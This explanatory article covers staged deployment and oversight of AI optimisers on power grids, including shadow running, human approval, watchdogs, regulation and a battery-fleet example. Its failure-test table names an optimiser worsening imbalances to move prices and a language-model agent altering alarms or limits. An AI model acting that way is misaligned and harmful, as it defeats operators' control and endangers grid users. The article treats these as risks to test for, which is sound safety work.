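ARIA said it changed the programme's direction because of the pace of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that proofs fail on grids. But in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". The plan's alternative is a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the grid, like the height of a ball in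 a bowl. If that number always falls until the grid settles, the grid is stable. An AI could search for the function, and a small trusted program could check it.

Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people would have to audit. Energy is still listed as a possible application, but the programme ends in late 2027. For now, a grid operator can reasonably demand proof of narrow properties, such as a battery's output staying under a cap, but probably not proof that a large grid will remain stable under a learned controller.

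### The case for stages

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, recommends starting with "shadow mode", in which the AI makes decisions alongside staff for some months but cannot act on them. Next, the AI makes recommendations for people to approve, and only later does it run specific functions in closed loop. The degree of supervision depends on the possible harm. Software that writes messages to customers about power cuts can run alone, but a person should supervise software that controls a transmission breaker.

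The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) favours keeping human expertise in the loop. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in grid operations in 2024. Stewart and colleagues list it among the reports that describe common pitfalls and successful strategies, and they cite a NERC report's warning that people often wrongly assume an AI reasons as they do.

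Supporters of a staged approach can point out that waiting for proof has risks too. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of doing without AI as moderate for autonomous grid control and high for fault detection. They describe a system at Entergy Louisiana that reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. They say the system both predicted which transformers would fail and rerouted power automatically, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI acting on its own.

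The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide when a stage is complete. The Idaho report gives the example of an AI whose recommendations proved correct 99% of the time. An optimiser that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so at that accuracy nearly three a day could be wrong. Some errors would only waste money, but others could overload a line, so operators need a separate count of the dangerous ones.

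Stewart and colleagues suggest that utilities can relax independent checks on the AI as trust grows, while keeping them as a safety net. Tabas and Zhang's work is a reason for caution, because their policy looked safe until it was exposed to new disturbances. A clean record achieved under independent checks is also partly due to those checks, so it is weaker evidence that the AI would be safe without them.

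### What each stage should show

The table adds one stage before the Idaho sequence and one after it. Stewart and colleagues note that there is no standard way to test AI for safe use on a grid, so the criteria are illustrative.

| Stage | What the operator measures | What stops progress | How control returns to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Limits broken in recorded and deliberately difficult periods, including after the loss of any one element | A breach that another controller could have avoided | Staff never gave it up |
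| Shadow running | Limits that live commands would have broken, missing data, computing time | A dangerous command, a missed deadline, or predictions that drift from measurements | Staff never gave it up |
| Advice | Rejected recommendations, time to decide, deliberate errors that staff catch | Staff approve dangerous errors or cannot explain their approvals | Staff ignore the advice and use their existing tools |
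| Narrow closed loop | Filter interventions, near misses per hour, results of hand-back drills | Any breach, unexplained command or failed drill | The optimiser returns gradually to a fixed schedule, and staff can switch it off |
| Wider authority | The same, plus the reactions of other optimisers | More interventions, or a change to the software or the grid | The optimiser returns to the narrow limits, then to the schedule |

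Replay and shadow running cannot show whether an optimiser's commands would cause an overshoot or a growing oscillation, because the grid is responding to someone else's commands. The operator needs simulations to look for these problems. The advice stage can make an optimiser look safer than it is, because staff reject its worst suggestions. The operator can correct for this by simulating what each rejected suggestion would have done.

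These stages are also too short to establish a low failure rate. After 90 days without a failure, the true rate could still be about one a month. The limits on the optimiser's first closed-loop operation therefore have to be narrow enough that a failure would do little harm.

Handing back control can itself disturb the grid. If a battery fleet drops to zero when someone presses the off switch, the effect is like a power station tripping. Stewart and colleagues compare a good hand-back to an autopilot returning control to the pilots in complex conditions, but people have the least time to understand the situation then. A grid optimiser should instead fall back to a schedule that stays safe long enough for staff to take over. According to the Idaho report, some utilities already use "watchdog" programs that monitor an AI's input data and processing time and raise an alert when something is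 wrong.

### Is human approval a real safeguard?

Approval is useful only if people have time to check what they approve. If each check takes two minutes, checking one recommendation every five minutes takes 9.6 hours of work a day, and checking one command a minute takes 48. The Iberian grid collapsed in less time than one check would take. People therefore can't approve each command in fast control, but they can approve limits on those commands in advance.

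Over-reliance is harder to detect than lack of time. If 99% of recommendations are right, an operator who approves everything will also be right 99% of the time and will get little practice at refusing. The approval rate alone does not show whether staff are checking. A better test is to insert known errors into the recommendations and block them from reaching the equipment. If staff approve five out of 20, they are catching only about three-quarters of such errors. Stewart and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can also erode the skills staff need when it is unavailable.

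After an incident, staff must be able to reconstruct what the system did. This requires records of every input, command, filter intervention and human response, with synchronised clocks and the exact software version. Investigators should be able to rerun the same version on the same inputs and get the same command. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same inputs, so its logs should also include every tool request and result. The Idaho report recommends giving operators short explanations, for example that the AI adjusted a transformer because voltage at one point was out of range. These help, but an explanation can be wrong even when the command is sound. GridDebugAgent's report on high voltages, for example, was probably wrong.

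Approval in one control room also does not ensure that neighbouring control rooms act consistently. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that decisions can become misaligned when only some operators have AI assistance.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Providers of such AI will have to manage risks, build in automatic logging, and show that it is accurate and robust. They will also have to let people override or stop it and help them avoid relying on it too much. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

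It is less clear which optimisers the Act covers. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A learned safety filter would probably qualify. An optimiser that runs batteries for profit might not, although its mistakes could overload a line, and a conventional solver may not count as AI. The amendment also clarified parts of the Act's scope, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so operators need to check the amended text. Under the 2024 version, providers of high-risk AI for electricity supply assess their own compliance. That version sets no maximum failure rate and requires no mathematical proof.

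North American grid operators must meet NERC's reliability standards whatever software they use, but Stewart and colleagues find that existing standards do not fully address risks specific to AI. For example, NERC's CIP-010 standard requires utilities to track changes to important computer systems against a recorded baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's model update can change how a tool behaves without changing that baseline. A utility can close this gap by requiring suppliers to report every model update and repeating the tests after each one.

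The newest NERC proposals concern data centres as consumers of electricity, not AI that controls the grid. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted requirements for computational loads to federal regulators in November 2026. The draft covered loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026).

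The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance warns that models can drift and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed, and it recommends continuous testing and human oversight.

### A battery fleet with authority over 50 MW

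Suppose a company wants its optimiser to run 50 MW of batteries for profit, using the imbalance price. Going from full charging to full discharging is a swing of 100 MW. The batteries are in a district whose own demand ranges from 10 to 45 MW, and two 60 MW transformers connect it to the wider grid. The N-1 rule requires

demand + charging ≤ 60 MW

Charging at 50 MW during peak demand would bring the total load to 95 MW, and losing one transformer would then push the other to 158% of its rating.

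Replay would use two years of recorded prices and demand, along with the simulated tests in the table below. Shadow running would continue until it had covered a winter peak and many quiet nights. In the advice stage, the optimiser would propose a plan for each quarter-hour, and staff would need more than three hours a day to check all 96.

The first closed-loop limit can protect the transformers even if the optimiser cannot be trusted. If a separate limiter caps the fleet at 10 MW in either direction, the district will draw at most 55 MW, whatever the optimiser commands or the meters show. This proof relies on the transformers' ratings and the highest expected demand, and it does not cover voltage or the combined effect of many fleets.

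The operator could give the optimiser more authority by raising the charging cap to 25 MW and then 50 MW, while the limiter held charging below 55 MW minus measured demand. Safety would then depend on the demand meter. If the meter froze at 10 MW while demand rose to 45 MW, the limiter would allow 45 MW of charging, and the district would draw 90 MW. An independent meter on the transformers would reveal the error, and the limiter could return the fleet to the 10 MW cap.

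| Failure | Test that would catch it | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Objective omits the N-1 rule | Simulate the loss of a transformer after every replayed command | More than 60 MW on the other transformer |
| Penalty smaller than the saving | Replay with price differences ten times the highest on record | The optimiser plans to break a limit |
| Wrong equipment record | Enter a transformer's rating as 80 MW in the optimiser's database | The limiter allows a total above 60 MW |
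| Frozen meter | Freeze the demand reading on a hardware-in-the-loop rig | Charging is still above 10 MW after ten minutes |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Search for the most harmful mix of prices, demand and outages | A breach that another controller could have avoided |
| Herding | Simulate 200, 450 and 1,000 MW of other batteries responding to the same delayed price | Larger minute-by-minute imbalances than with the fleet idle |
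| Profiting from a worse imbalance | Let the simulated price respond to the fleet, and give the optimiser perfect forecasts | The optimiser adds to the imbalance to move the price |
| Fast voltage swings | Simulate full swings in millisecond steps | A growing oscillation or voltage out of range |
| No energy left when needed | Simulate a four-hour evening shortage | The fleet cannot deliver reserve it has promised |
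| Harmful fallback | Cut communications at full output on the rig | Output changes by more than 5 MW per minute |
| Misread instruction, if a language model sets the goals | Ask for fewer alarms on a copy of the control system | The agent tries to change an alarm or a limit |

Herding is the hardest of these failures to test on the real grid before the fleet has full authority. At 10 MW, the fleet's effect on the price may be too small to measure. Even the full 100 MW swing would change continental Europe's frequency by only about 0.004 Hz, but thirty such fleets running the same software could together change it by 0.11 Hz. The grid operator would therefore have to limit the total capacity under each supplier's software as well as the size of each fleet. If the supplier updates that software, all thirty fleets should return to the 10 MW cap until the new version passes the same tests.
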